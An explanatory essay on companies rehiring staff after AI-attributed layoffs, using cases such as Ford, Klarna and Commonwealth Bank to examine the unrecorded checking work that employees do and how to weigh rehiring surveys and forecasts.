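# What failed workforce automation reveals about hidden human oversight in AI deployments

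## Rehiring after AI job cuts, and the checking inside ordinary jobs

In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers. The AI tools it had used for quality control had not performed as well as it expected, according to the Associated Press report *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* (Bussewitz, 2026).

Like Ford, the Swedish payments firm Klarna has reversed course. It began recruiting customer service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive acknowledged that it had gone too far in using a chatbot to cut costs. Nobody knows how common this pattern, nicknamed the "AI boomerang", is, partly because firms do not always announce their reversals.

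For anyone deciding whether to take people out of a process, the useful question about such cases is what mistakes those people had been catching. An employer that cuts a job usually knows what the job produced, but is much less likely to know how many mistakes the worker noticed and fixed before anyone else saw them. Hiring managers told Robert Half, a staffing firm, that they had filled jobs like the ones they had cut because the work needed human oversight and skills such as quality control. But a staffing firm has an interest in that answer, and "oversight" could refer to many kinds of work.

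A *reversal* is a case in which a firm or agency restores human work that it had cut or handed to automation, by rehiring, new hiring or cancelling redundancies. The restored work need not go to the same people. *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026) described the Ford engineers as rehired, but the phrase "hired or promoted" could include people who were new to the company or had never left it. *Hidden oversight* is the checking, correcting and stopping that workers do as part of ordinary work and that no job description or metric records. It is narrower than what Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, described to Bussewitz as invisible work, which included sensing moods, holding impromptu meetings and building trust in a team. These activities may matter a great deal to a firm without directly stopping a mistake.

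### Work as described and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish *work-as-imagined*, which is what people assume about how work should go, from *work-as-done*, which is how someone actually does it, on one occasion or routinely. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, traced the distinction to French ergonomists writing in 1955 and argued that nobody can prescribe work precisely, in practice or in principle. Whoever writes a procedure has to imagine the conditions in which people will follow it. In an accounts office, that means assuming that the documents arrive complete and that the supplier filled them in correctly. Makers of chips and medicines can, at considerable cost, keep conditions steady enough to prescribe work almost precisely, but most workplaces cannot.

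A team automating a job it has never done is planning someone else's work, from another place and at another time. It gets little of the feedback that lets people notice quickly when a plan for their own day fails. For Hollnagel, the gap between planned and actual work may or may not cause trouble, and it is a source of information about how the work gets done rather than a fault to eliminate.

A real accounts office shows how much work an official procedure can leave out. In 1979 Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Xerox, studied a clerk and her supervisor there, and she described the episode in *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983). The official procedure had seven steps. In brief, the purchasing office issues an order, the receiving department marks off the goods, and the accounts office matches both documents with the supplier's invoice, checks the price, quantity and tax, pays the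 supplier, and files the documents.

Then an overdue invoice arrived for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The original order was missing. The receiving record showed that all eight items had been delivered, but the paid file showed payment for only items 3 and 8. According to the files, the company still owed money for six items, yet the supplier was asking for payment for only two and said this invoice was the last one.

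The clerk found the answer on the invoice for item 8, which the office had already paid. The file held only page 2 of that invoice. The page showed $117 in tax, too much for the three units listed at $156. Even if $156 was the price of each unit, the tax rate would be 25 percent. The tax must also have covered the goods on the missing page, so the company had already paid for them. The supervisor told the clerk to phone the supplier, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for page 1.

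None of the seven steps includes reading a tax line as evidence of a lost page, and the finished file would not show that anyone had done so. Suchman explained that in such cases the staff establish the bill's history, pay it as though the record were complete, and fill in the missing papers afterwards. She said this is not faking, because producing an orderly record is the job. But a tidy file looks much the same whether the papers matched at once or two people had to puzzle over them, so a designer who works from the files will see a smooth procedure. Suchman warned that a system based on that procedure leaves people to solve these puzzles before they can enter anything. She offered this single episode from one office as suggestive only, but it does show how skilled checking drops out of the record.

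Sociologists call much of this *articulation work*. Strauss (1988), in *The Articulation of Project Work*, used the term for fitting tasks, sequences of tasks and larger lines of work together so that the work keeps flowing. Some people do this explicitly as an assigned duty, while others do it implicitly, such as the secretaries on research projects, whom Strauss called unsung coordinators. Bowker and Star, in *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work*, describe it more simply as work that gets things back on track when something unexpected happens. They found much of it among head nurses, air traffic controllers and parents.

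*Invisible work* is the wider term. Star and Strauss (1999) argued in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People see work through indicators, such as a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and the indicators change with the context. A manager who counts invoices processed per day will see a clerk processing invoices but may miss the checking the clerk does as part of that work.

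Nardi (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, her introduction to the journal issue containing that article, warned that reorganisations often eliminate valuable invisible work because nobody allots time or staff to work nobody has recognised. Telephone operators were one of her examples. Phone companies treated their work as rote and scripted it to the second, while operators were helping callers who had lost their heating and did not know whom to ring. At the phone company US West, designers had built a partly automated directory service around a standard "canonical call", and the first prototype did badly. The researcher Michael Muller and his colleagues then studied how operators handled vague requests and used their findings to redivide the conversation between machine and operator. Customers and operators both preferred the new version, which also took less time per inquiry.

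Automation can also add invisible work. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025) is a first-person account of getting a generative AI tool into use inside an organisation. Much of the work it describes was political. In one instance, bureaucratic inertia caused months of delay until a senior academic intervened. The account gives only one insider's side of a dispute, but a staffing plan that counts only the hours a tool saves leaves out this kind of work.

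### An accounts clerk's morning

An invented example makes it easier to separate the acts. Suppose that a clerk pays suppliers for one of a firm's two warehouses.

The clerk's first invoice of the day is from a packaging wholesaler, for £1,860. The payment software has compared the invoice number with every number already paid and found no match, but the clerk remembers paying this wholesaler the same amount two weeks ago. She looks up the old invoice, sees that the new one has the same number with an A added at the end, and rejects the new one as a duplicate.

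The stray letter bothers her, so she phones the wholesaler. It changed its billing software at the weekend, and the new software has reissued every invoice from the past month with an A on the end, so a dozen more are on their way.

At eleven the clerk puts a haulier's £9,400 invoice on hold until she can reach the firm's owner. The invoice meets every rule. It matches the order and the delivery record, the tax is right, a manager has approved it, and the haulier's new bank details came in on the proper form. But the owner has always phoned before changing anything, and this invoice is ten days earlier in the month than any before it.

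Before lunch she tells the colleague who pays suppliers for the other warehouse about the letter A and the haulier.

| What the clerk did | What a task list would record | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the duplicate | A duplicate check | That the number check had passed it and her memory of the amount caught it |
| Phoned the wholesaler | At most, a supplier query | That a dozen more duplicates were coming, all of which the software would pass |
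| Held the haulier's payment | A late payment | Her reason for holding it |
| Warned her colleague | Nothing | The warning |

Software that took over this task list could complete every item and still pay the wholesaler twice. The second payment would be an *escaped error*, a mistake that passes every check and reaches a customer, product or decision.

The hold is a harder case because the haulier's invoice breaks no rule. The clerk is applying an *unstated requirement*, a condition that work must meet to be fit for use but that no specification, test or script contains. Here the condition is roughly that news of a change of bank details should reach the firm in this owner's usual way. She may be wrong. If the haulier has simply changed banks, she has delayed an honest supplier's money, and the late payment will count against her. Hidden oversight can do harm as well as good, and a check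 isn't shown to be worth making just because nobody recorded it.

The conversation with the colleague is the easiest part to lose. *Vignette 1*, a short description of a catering firm's invoice office credited to Anderson, Hughes and Sharrock, notes that staff could see and overhear one another's work. Each invoice also carried stamps, initials and dates that showed a worker almost at a glance who had done what to it. A software system can easily reproduce the stamps, but somebody would have to think of replacing what staff learned by overhearing one another.

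### What she could have written down

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people use reliably but cannot fully write down. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued for it in his article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) and later wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and even while holding a mistaken theory of how she does it. People recognize a familiar face, yet any description they can give would fit millions of others. The British police of the time had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among several.

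Polanyi explained this by how attention works. A doctor focuses on the disease and relies on many small signs without focusing on each one, much as a batsman watches the ball and would miss the stroke if he looked at the bat. Medical students therefore have to learn diagnosis at the bedside, under a teacher, as well as from books.

Hidden oversight and tacit knowledge overlap but are different, and an employer gains a lot by separating them. Much of what the clerk knows could be written down but hasn't been. If someone asked her about the letter A, she could quickly give a rule: compare the supplier and the amount as well as the number. She would find it harder to explain why she held the haulier's payment. She could mention the missing phone call and the early date, but might still be unable to say why the same two facts would not worry her with another supplier. Polanyi accepted that close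 study can recover part of a skill. Motion studies, which break a physical task into separate movements, identify some of the acts involved, but they are always incomplete because the learner must still discover how to combine them.

Tacit knowledge is not always beyond a machine either. Polanyi's claim was about what people can state, and machine-learning systems can learn from examples much that nobody has stated as rules, as face-recognition software routinely does. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) sensibly suggests that developers consider leaving tasks to people where learning methods cannot recover the tacit part, and that they try to measure where those limits are. But when oversight is hidden, the examples a system would need may not exist. The firm's ledger records the clerk's hold as a late payment, so any training data drawn from the ledger would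 too.

### Doing, checking and supervising

The clerk filled three roles that morning, though the firm paid her for one. She did the work when she matched invoices with orders and prepared them for payment. She checked individual outputs when she rejected the duplicate and held the haulier's invoice. She also supervised a running system when she worked out that the software's duplicate check would fail on a dozen upcoming invoices and warned the other person who depended on it.

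Checking and supervising require different information. To check an invoice, a clerk needs that invoice and something to compare it with. To supervise the payment process, she needs to notice a pattern across many invoices or a change in the world outside, and she needs the authority to stop the process. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, distinguishes people trained to take over control from an AI system, experts who evaluate single outputs and edge cases, and people who understand technical failures. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers both check and supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The developers watched agents work, stopped them midway, and reviewed the results afterwards. They also did some of their oversight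 before the agent started, by restricting what it could do and drafting plans with it.

When the firm cuts the clerk's job, software takes over the matching. The budget showed one salary for both the matching and the checking, so nothing prompts a manager to ask who will now question an odd payment or notice that the process itself has gone wrong. Other people may catch some of these problems, but auditors usually sample payments after the money has gone, and suppliers are quicker to complain about a missing payment than a double one.

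Appointing a reviewer does not necessarily restore the checking. In the experiment behind *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed level from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. A firm could therefore have a diligent, confident reviewer and still miss important errors. The invented clerk did better with the wholesaler because she sought out a fact that was in none of the documents in front of her.

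### Why AI researchers have a stake in this

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI whose work is too large, fast or difficult for people to check directly. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 about making effective use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues in 2022 considered systems that might outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that in practice an agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or outside what the reviewer understands. One of several proposed methods is to have AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Workplace evidence is relevant because the supervisor of an AI system and the clerk with the haulier's invoice both have to recognise errors without a complete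 written standard to check the work against. *Comprehension Audits* also reports finding no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, which is a reason to study organisations that have already tried to run a process with fewer human checkers. The comparison is limited because the clerk understood invoices better than the payment software did, and people who oversee a system more capable than themselves will not have that advantage.

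## How to judge what a rehiring case proves

When a company cuts a team, says that AI will do the work, and is hiring again a year later, the reason is sometimes that the team had been catching mistakes the AI let through. But a company can do all of this even if the AI never failed, or never did the work at all.

Six questions help to tell such cases apart.

1. Did AI cause the cut? A firm may name AI when falling sales or a gap in the budget drove the decision.
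2. Did the firm actually hand the work to AI, and if so, to which system and when? Some firms cut first and look for a system afterwards. The date matters because a chatbot that failed in 2024 is weak evidence about a system on sale today.
3. What failed, and who says so? A count of wrong payments is worth more than a statement that quality fell.
4. Did the same work return? New staff may have an old job title and different duties, or the old duties under a new title.
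5. What else changed between the cut and the hiring?
6. Who gains from the story?

Suppose the invented firm from the previous section lets its accounts clerk go in January, announces that AI now approves invoices, and in September advertises for an "accounts payable analyst". Before the cut, the accounts office paid 1,000 invoices a month for her warehouse, and about two were duplicates. If it now pays 1,500 and three are duplicates, the error rate has not changed, and the firm probably just has more invoices than its staff can handle.

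If the warehouse still pays 1,000 invoices a month and nine are duplicates, the checking has got worse or more duplicates are arriving. A supplier's new billing software, for example, could send more duplicates to any office. The firm's other warehouse kept its clerk and buys from many of the same suppliers. If duplicate payments there stayed at two a month, the firm has good reason to think that losing the first clerk mattered. Few published cases include this kind of evidence.

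### Cuts that companies blame on AI

Companies have an incentive to blame AI for job cuts that have other causes. Investors may like to hear that a firm is automating, and executives can talk about AI instead of weak sales. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calls this "AI washing". He said in February 2026 that some of it was happening alongside real displacement and that he did not know the proportions, as Angelo reported in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (2026). A New Jersey employers' association summarised a survey by the job-search site Resume.org under the headline *Survey finds 6 in 10 companies make AI the scapegoat for layoffs*. That would make the practice very common, though a survey can only count the companies willing to admit it.

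The monthly totals also suggest that the label is unreliable. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. The drop does not reflect a decline in AI's ability to do office work. A few large announcements can swing a month's total, but employers may also have changed the reason they preferred to give. By October, they had attributed more of the year's cuts to market and economic conditions than to AI.

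AI can also lead to job cuts without taking over any of the work. Microsoft and Meta have said they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash, while both were spending heavily on AI infrastructure. If such a company later rehires, it may be because its budget has recovered. The rehiring would not be evidence about what AI can do, because no AI had replaced the people who left.

The causes of a layoff can't always be separated. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns, as Lichtenberg reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). In such a case, which jobs are cut may depend on the technology, while the timing may depend on the economy. There is then no good answer to whether AI was "the" cause, and it is more useful to ask whether the firm would have cut the same jobs in a good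 year.

A job cut is also poor evidence that the AI worked. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of those that had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80 percent reported workforce reductions, and Angelo noted that the rate was nearly the same whether the technology had brought high returns, low returns or worse results than before. Many of these firms seem to have cut jobs because of what they expected from the technology, or for unrelated reasons.

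### Other reasons for work to come back

Even where AI did take over the work, employers may rehire people for reasons unrelated to missed mistakes. Each possible reason for rehiring would leave different evidence.

| Why people returned | What an investigator should expect to find |
|---|---|
| The cut removed checks that the AI did not make | Escaped errors per unit of work rose after the cut, and the new staff spend their time on errors of that kind |
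| The firm had cut for another reason and blamed AI | No AI system was running on the work when the cut took effect, and the firm also cut teams that AI did not touch |
| Demand came back | Orders, calls or invoices rose while the error rate stayed level, and teams without AI also hired |
| A union, regulator or court applied pressure | The reversal followed a dispute or a legal filing, with no earlier change in the error figures |
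| The firm wanted cheaper staff | The duties match the old ones, but the new jobs pay less or are in another country |

Returning demand is a serious alternative to missing human oversight as an explanation for rehiring. *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) reports a Robert Half survey that asked hiring managers why they had restored positions. Some 40 percent said the jobs needed institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace, 39 percent named relationship management, 39 percent named increased business demand, and 38 percent said the work needed more human oversight and quality control than they had expected. These figures total far more than 100 percent, so managers could evidently choose several reasons, but they cited increased demand about as often as the need for more oversight.

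It can be hard to tell whether an employer reversed job cuts because it changed its mind or because outsiders pressured it. When Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts after introducing a voice bot, it said its assessment had been wrong and the roles "were not redundant", in a statement quoted in Human Resources Director's *When AI redundancies backfire*. The bank conceded that it still needed the jobs, but the statement doesn't show whether it learned this from its own figures or from people contesting the cuts.

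Rehiring is also harder to interpret when the jobs move offshore. Forrester predicted that most companies reversing AI layoffs would switch to cheaper offshore staff, according to TechSpot. Suppose a firm in Ohio cuts 50 claims handlers and hires 50 in Manila a year later. The AI has not replaced people, but a count of the firm's American staff would show a lasting cut. The move is also only weak evidence about hidden oversight. The firm has learned that it needs people to do the work, but it may not know whether the Ohio staff were catching errors that the Manila staff will miss.

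Job advertisements can help because they list duties and pay. The head of Metaintro, a job search engine, told The Washington Times (2026) that companies were reposting junior jobs resembling ones they had eliminated six to twelve months earlier. An investigator could compare the old and new advertisements. If only the new one lists reviewing AI output as a duty, the firm has probably made a separate job of checking that used to be part of another job. The comparison wouldn't show how well the earlier staff had done that checking.

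### What the surveys counted

Published figures on rehiring range from about 5 percent to more than two thirds. The best-known come from five companies that sell services or software to employers. Careerminds, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs, published its survey as *AI-led layoffs* (2026). Robert Half gives its main figure in *Navigating the AI era*. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes in some detail the method used by SHL, which sells tests for assessing job candidates and staff. HRTechEdge's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports the result from Orgvue, which makes workforce planning software. Visier, a workforce data company, gave its analysis to Axios for *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking*.

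| Company | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careerminds | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the past year, February 2026 | Share of cut roles that each firm with AI-led layoffs had refilled | 32.7% of firms refilled 25–50% of the roles; 35.6% refilled more than half |
| Robert Half | More than 2,000 US hiring managers, July 2026 | Managers who restored the same or similar positions, among those whose organisations had cut positions because of AI | 32% |
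| SHL | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK, June–July 2026 | Workers who said that AI had replaced them and the same employer had then asked them back | 19.1% in the US, 13% in the UK, 16% overall |
| Orgvue | Organisations that had cut jobs expecting savings from AI | Organisations that later had to rehire | 32% |
| Visier | Records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies worldwide | Laid-off people whom their former employer rehired, whatever the reason for the layoff | 5.3% |

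The same events can produce very different rehiring figures. Suppose three firms each cut 20 roles. One restores none, and the other two restore six each, filling three of those 12 roles with people who had lost their jobs and the rest with newcomers. A survey of firms would find that two thirds had refilled at least a quarter of the roles they cut. A count of roles would show that 20 percent were restored, and a count of people would show that 5 percent came back.

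The figures can coexist, but some may still be wrong. SHL's American result is very hard to believe if taken literally. About 160 million people in the United States have jobs, and 19.1 percent of them is roughly 30 million. According to Gallup, the official statistics recorded 1.9 million layoffs and discharges of every kind in March 2026. At that rate, it would take about 16 months to reach 30 million, and AI would have to have caused every layoff and every worker would have to have been invited back. Perhaps many respondents were thinking of a task that software took over, or filled in an online form carelessly. The five-point margin of error that CNBC reported does not cover such mistakes, because it accounts only for random sampling error.

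SHL also surveyed only people who had a job, which leaves out anyone who lost work to AI and was still looking. It recorded invitations to return, which workers can turn down. The headline on Hong's article changed the meaning again by describing nearly 20 percent of US workers *replaced by AI* as being asked back, when SHL's figure was a share of all respondents.

The same mistake affects Robert Half's result. The firm's 32 percent is a share of managers whose organisations had eliminated positions. But in *The AI hiring paradox*, an article on its own site, the firm wrote that 3 in 10 employers had eliminated positions and later restored them, which sounds like a share of all employers. It is also uncertain whether AI caused the cuts. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) described them as made "primarily because of AI", while Robert Half's own summary refers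 to positions eliminated "after implementing AI". After adopting AI, a firm can eliminate a position for unrelated reasons.

Robert Half's results are at least fairly steady. An earlier US round gave 29 percent, and a separate survey of 1,365 Canadian hiring managers gave 34 percent, according to HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. Finance had the highest rate of any field in the earlier round, at 44 percent. The rates by field deserve less weight, because about 2,000 managers were spread over several fields and only some had cut anyone.

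If 32 percent of the managers whose organisations had cut jobs for AI restored positions, and 38 percent of those cited oversight and quality control, then the share relevant to hidden oversight is about 12 percent. That is a substantial minority, but it is far from showing that most AI layoffs fail because nobody was left to check the work.

Careerminds reported a stronger result, with 54.6 percent of respondents saying that the technology had required more human oversight than they had anticipated. The headings in its report need checking against the text, however. According to one heading, 75 percent of organisations found that the redundancies cost more than they saved. In the text below it, 30.9 percent said so, and another 42.4 percent broke even. Roughly three quarters therefore made no net saving, which is still a poor result but not the one stated in the heading.

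Visier's figure rests on employers' staff records, not on memory or opinion, but it covers every kind of layoff and counts only people who went back to the same employer. A firm that replaced 50 clerks with software and later hired 50 different clerks would add no rehires to the count. The figure is most useful as a baseline. The rate has been relatively stable since 2018, so employers were already taking back about one laid-off person in twenty several years before they could have handed office work to modern chatbots. It has risen recently, but Andrea Derler of Visier told Axios that the data could not easily show why.

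Another common figure, that 55 percent of employers regret their AI layoffs, seems to be attributed to two different sources. The HR Digest's *55% of Companies Regret AI Layoffs, HR Leaders Need to Take Note* credits Orgvue, while Recruiting News Network's *55 percent of leaders regret AI layoffs* credits a Forrester survey. HR Reporter also traces a finding of "over half" to a 2025 Orgvue survey, so people are probably counting one survey twice. Either way, the figure doesn't measure rehiring, because a manager can regret a layoff for the damage it did to morale and never refill the job.

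### Forecasts are a separate matter

News reports often cite forecasts alongside these surveys as though the predicted rehiring had already happened. Forrester predicted in late 2025 that about half of AI-attributed layoffs would be quietly reversed, and Careerminds gives 2027 as the date for those reversals. Gartner has made several predictions that are easy to confuse.

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting to shrink their customer service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. People keep their jobs when a firm drops a plan to cut them, so this is not a forecast of rehiring. In February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed headcount reductions to AI would rehire staff for similar functions under different job titles.

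Then Gartner switched from counting companies to counting employees. In June 2026 it expected "up to 30%" of employees displaced by AI to be rehired by 2029. In September it dropped "up to" and wrote that 30 percent would need to be rehired. The October version added a condition in its title, "if Organizations Don't Overhaul Workforce Planning". Each change affects what would count as a wrong forecast. Rehiring 3 percent would satisfy "up to 30%". Under the October condition, if few people are rehired by 2029, Gartner can say that employers took its advice, some of which it sells. Tilo noted in *AI rebounding will cost more* (2026) that Gartner introduced a planning framework along with the October forecast.

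As of December 2026, none of these forecasts has reached its target date. Whether they look on course depends on the survey. The February forecast was that half of companies would rehire. The share that has done so is already above half among Careerminds' respondents, but about a third among Robert Half's and Orgvue's. The forecast for 2029 looks much harder to meet if "rehired" means that the same people return, because the rate would have to reach nearly six times the 5.3 percent that Visier found.

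### Successes and retreats that make no news

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The reversals with published numbers, Ford's 350 engineers and Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs, come to 395, or about 0.2 percent of that total. Even this overstates the share, because Ford's figure includes promotions. If employers took back laid-off workers at Visier's usual rate, about 11,000 of the 208,000 would return. At Gartner's forecast rate, about 62,000 would return, and in either case almost all of the returns would be missing from the news.

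The total is incomplete because, as Lichtenberg explained, it covers only layoffs that a company announced and blamed on AI. It misses hiring freezes, vacancies a firm decides not to advertise, and teams that shrink as people leave. A company that let its support team shrink from 60 to 40 and then hired 15 people would not appear among the cuts or the reversals.

Collections of cases also make failure look more common than it is, because reporters and researchers are less likely to hear about successes. A firm that automated a job without trouble has little to announce a year later, and journalists are not looking for it. Some of what these collections leave out appears in Careerminds' survey, where 21.4 percent of respondents said that AI had fully replaced the roles with no operational issues and 66.1 percent said that it had successfully replaced some of them. These answers carry some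 weight because they don't help Careerminds, whose report is about regret. In Gartner's October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20 percent had cut staff because of AI, and most said that they were serving more customers with a steady headcount, a gain that involves no layoff or rehiring to report.

Firms also hide reversals, which makes failure look rarer than it is. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that shareholders may have welcomed the original cuts, so executives are left to admit quietly that they were not ready for them. Reversals are harder to spot when firms rehire under new job titles or use offshore contractors. The Washington Times reported that IBM, Salesforce, Google and Meta had added undisclosed numbers of workers in redefined roles.

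Nobody knows which of these two biases is larger, so news stories cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. To estimate one, a researcher would have to start with the layoffs. She could take every company that blamed AI for layoffs in a given quarter, find out which ones had a system doing the work, and track their job advertisements, contractors and staff records for two or three years, whether or not anything went wrong.

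A single well-documented reversal can be valuable even if we don't know how common reversals are. It can show that a certain kind of check existed, that the automation did not make it, and what happened next. For a manager about to cut a similar job, that may be more useful than knowing whether 5 or 30 percent of other firms changed their minds.

### From an executive's remark to an official inquiry

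The evidence about a reversal can be ranked roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. An executive's or spokesperson's remark. It is cheap to make, and the speaker usually has a share price or a reputation to protect. Klarna's description of its new recruits as a "small number" of skilled people may be accurate, but an outsider cannot check it.
2. A survey of managers or workers. It gathers many accounts, which helps if the question is clear and the sample suits it. The people answering may still not know why their organisation acted, and the sponsor picks the headline.
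3. A specific admission that costs the speaker something. Commonwealth Bank named the number of jobs and called its own assessment an error. Firms rarely invent embarrassing facts about themselves, although they may admit a small mistake to avoid discussing a larger one.
4. Employment records and job advertisements. They can establish who left, who came back, and on what terms. They seldom contain the reason.
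5. Operating records from before and after the change, such as errors, complaints and repeated work, preferably alongside those of a similar team that kept its staff. They can show whether checking got worse, provided that somebody was recording the errors in the first place.
6. An official inquiry with the power to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. It can put the internal warnings beside the decisions that followed them, and hear from the people who used to do the job as well as those who cut it. Governments tend to order one only after serious harm, so inquiries reveal a great deal about how a bad failure happened and very little about how often automation fails.

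The more a reader could lose by acting on a case, the more evidence they need. If a spokesperson mentions in passing that an automated inspection missed a certain kind of fault, a factory with a similar system can spend an afternoon testing it on parts with that fault. But cancelling a whole automation project based on that remark alone would be a mistake.

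## Customer service: the work left after simple questions

The two best-known reversals, at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank, are both in customer service. Each company gave a bot questions that people used to answer, and each later conceded that it had misjudged how much it still needed people. Neither has published a list of the bot's mistakes. But some of the trouble can arise even when the bot makes no mistakes, because it can usually answer only the quick questions, leaving the slower ones to people.

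### Seventy percent of contacts, 38 percent of the work

Firms that use service bots often report a *containment rate*, the share of customer contacts that the bots close without passing them to a person. This rate counts contacts, so it can differ from the share of work the bots have taken over, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 contacts a month. Of these, 7,000 are simple, such as a balance request, and take a person 4 minutes each. The other 3,000 are hard, such as a missing payment, and take 15 minutes each. The staff spend 28,000 minutes on the simple contacts and 45,000 on the hard ones, for a total of 73,000.

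A bot that closes every simple contact has a containment rate of 70 percent, but it saves only 28,000 of the 73,000 minutes, or 38 percent. If 700 of the customers it handled come back because the answer did not solve their problem, and each is now a hard case, they add 10,500 minutes and the saving falls to 24 percent.

| | Contacts that staff handle | Staff minutes | Work saved |
|---|---|---|---|
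| No bot | 10,000 | 73,000 | None |
| Bot closes all the simple contacts | 3,000 | 45,000 | 38% |
| 700 of those return as hard cases | 3,700 | 55,500 | 24% |

The bot has still closed 7,000 contacts, now out of 10,700, so the containment rate falls only from 70 to 65 percent, even though the company loses more than a third of its saving. If about 1,870 customers came back, or 27 percent of those the bot dealt with, the company would save nothing.

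Suppose the company had ten service staff, all fully occupied. A manager who reads 70 percent containment as 70 percent less work will lay off seven. The remaining three can work 21,900 minutes a month, less than half of what the hard cases need even if no customers come back. The company will have to rehire three or four people, although the bot never gave a wrong answer, or about five if the 700 customers do return.

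### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, so its customers often get in touch about refunds, missing parcels and payment dates. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of all customer service chats (press release reproduced in FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported customer satisfaction on a par with human agents, 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries, and a resolution time of under 2 minutes, down from 11. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million gain from the assistant that year.

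In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski explained that those 700 agents worked for large outside suppliers, not for Klarna. The company had needed about 3,000 of these outside agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. Klarna had laid off around 800 of its own staff in 2022, after investors became more cautious, but none of them worked in customer service. It had also stopped hiring in late 2023, so its own workforce was shrinking as people left.

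The fate of the outsourced agents is less clear. In *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a podcast by Sequoia Capital, which has invested in both Klarna and OpenAI, Siemiatkowski said that as far as he knew nobody had lost a job, because the suppliers had plenty of other clients. He might not have heard about job losses at a supplier, however. Customer Experience Dive (2025) later wrote that Klarna had laid off workers when it introduced the assistant, and quoted Forrester analyst Kate Leggett as saying that the company lost service staff with institutional knowledge. Siemiatkowski's account is more specific about who employed the agents. But Leggett's point could hold either way, since an experienced agent whom a supplier moves to another client takes her knowledge of Klarna's customers with her.

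Klarna's figures fit the invented example quite well. The assistant handled two thirds of the chats but did the work of 700 agents, only 23 percent of the 3,000 total. If a full-time agent works about 150 hours a month, 700 agents could spend less than three minutes on each of the assistant's 2.3 million conversations. The remaining 2,300 or so agents had about 1.15 million chats to handle, or up to 18 minutes for each. The true time was shorter because they also had other work. Even so, the assistant seems to have taken mostly quick conversations.

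Most of the drop in resolution time came from shorter waits for customers, so it can't be counted as labour saved. Siemiatkowski, who gave the earlier figure as 14 minutes on the podcast, said that human agents often had several chats open at once, which left customers waiting for replies. Customers benefit from the assistant because it answers immediately.

Klarna also had some reason to think the assistant was good. Its developers had begun with a tool that helped staff settle disputes between shoppers and merchants, in which the company must gather evidence from both sides and decide who is right. Within about two months of launch, the tool cleared a backlog that had always existed. Then a bug left a few thousand customers unaware that they were talking to AI, and staff who read the transcripts thought the AI had done well. This was an informal check by people who wanted the project to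 succeed, but they were reading real conversations.

Preparing the assistant also made Klarna write down knowledge that it had previously left to its agents. Siemiatkowski said that people writing documentation for staff can assume that staff remember their training, but the AI was like an employee who arrives each morning having forgotten everything about Klarna. The company had to write manuals detailed enough for a stranger to follow. He thought the old manuals had been poor and that the human service had suffered too. The agents also got the better manuals, so automation made hidden knowledge easier to keep.

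Already in 2024, Siemiatkowski told Sequoia's hosts that there were many complex queries the assistant did not resolve well, and that human agents would not be going away soon. But he said no when they asked whether it was consistently worse than the old service in any way. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant that year, found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes a post in which he called it a filter in front of customer support.

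### What Klarna changed in 2025

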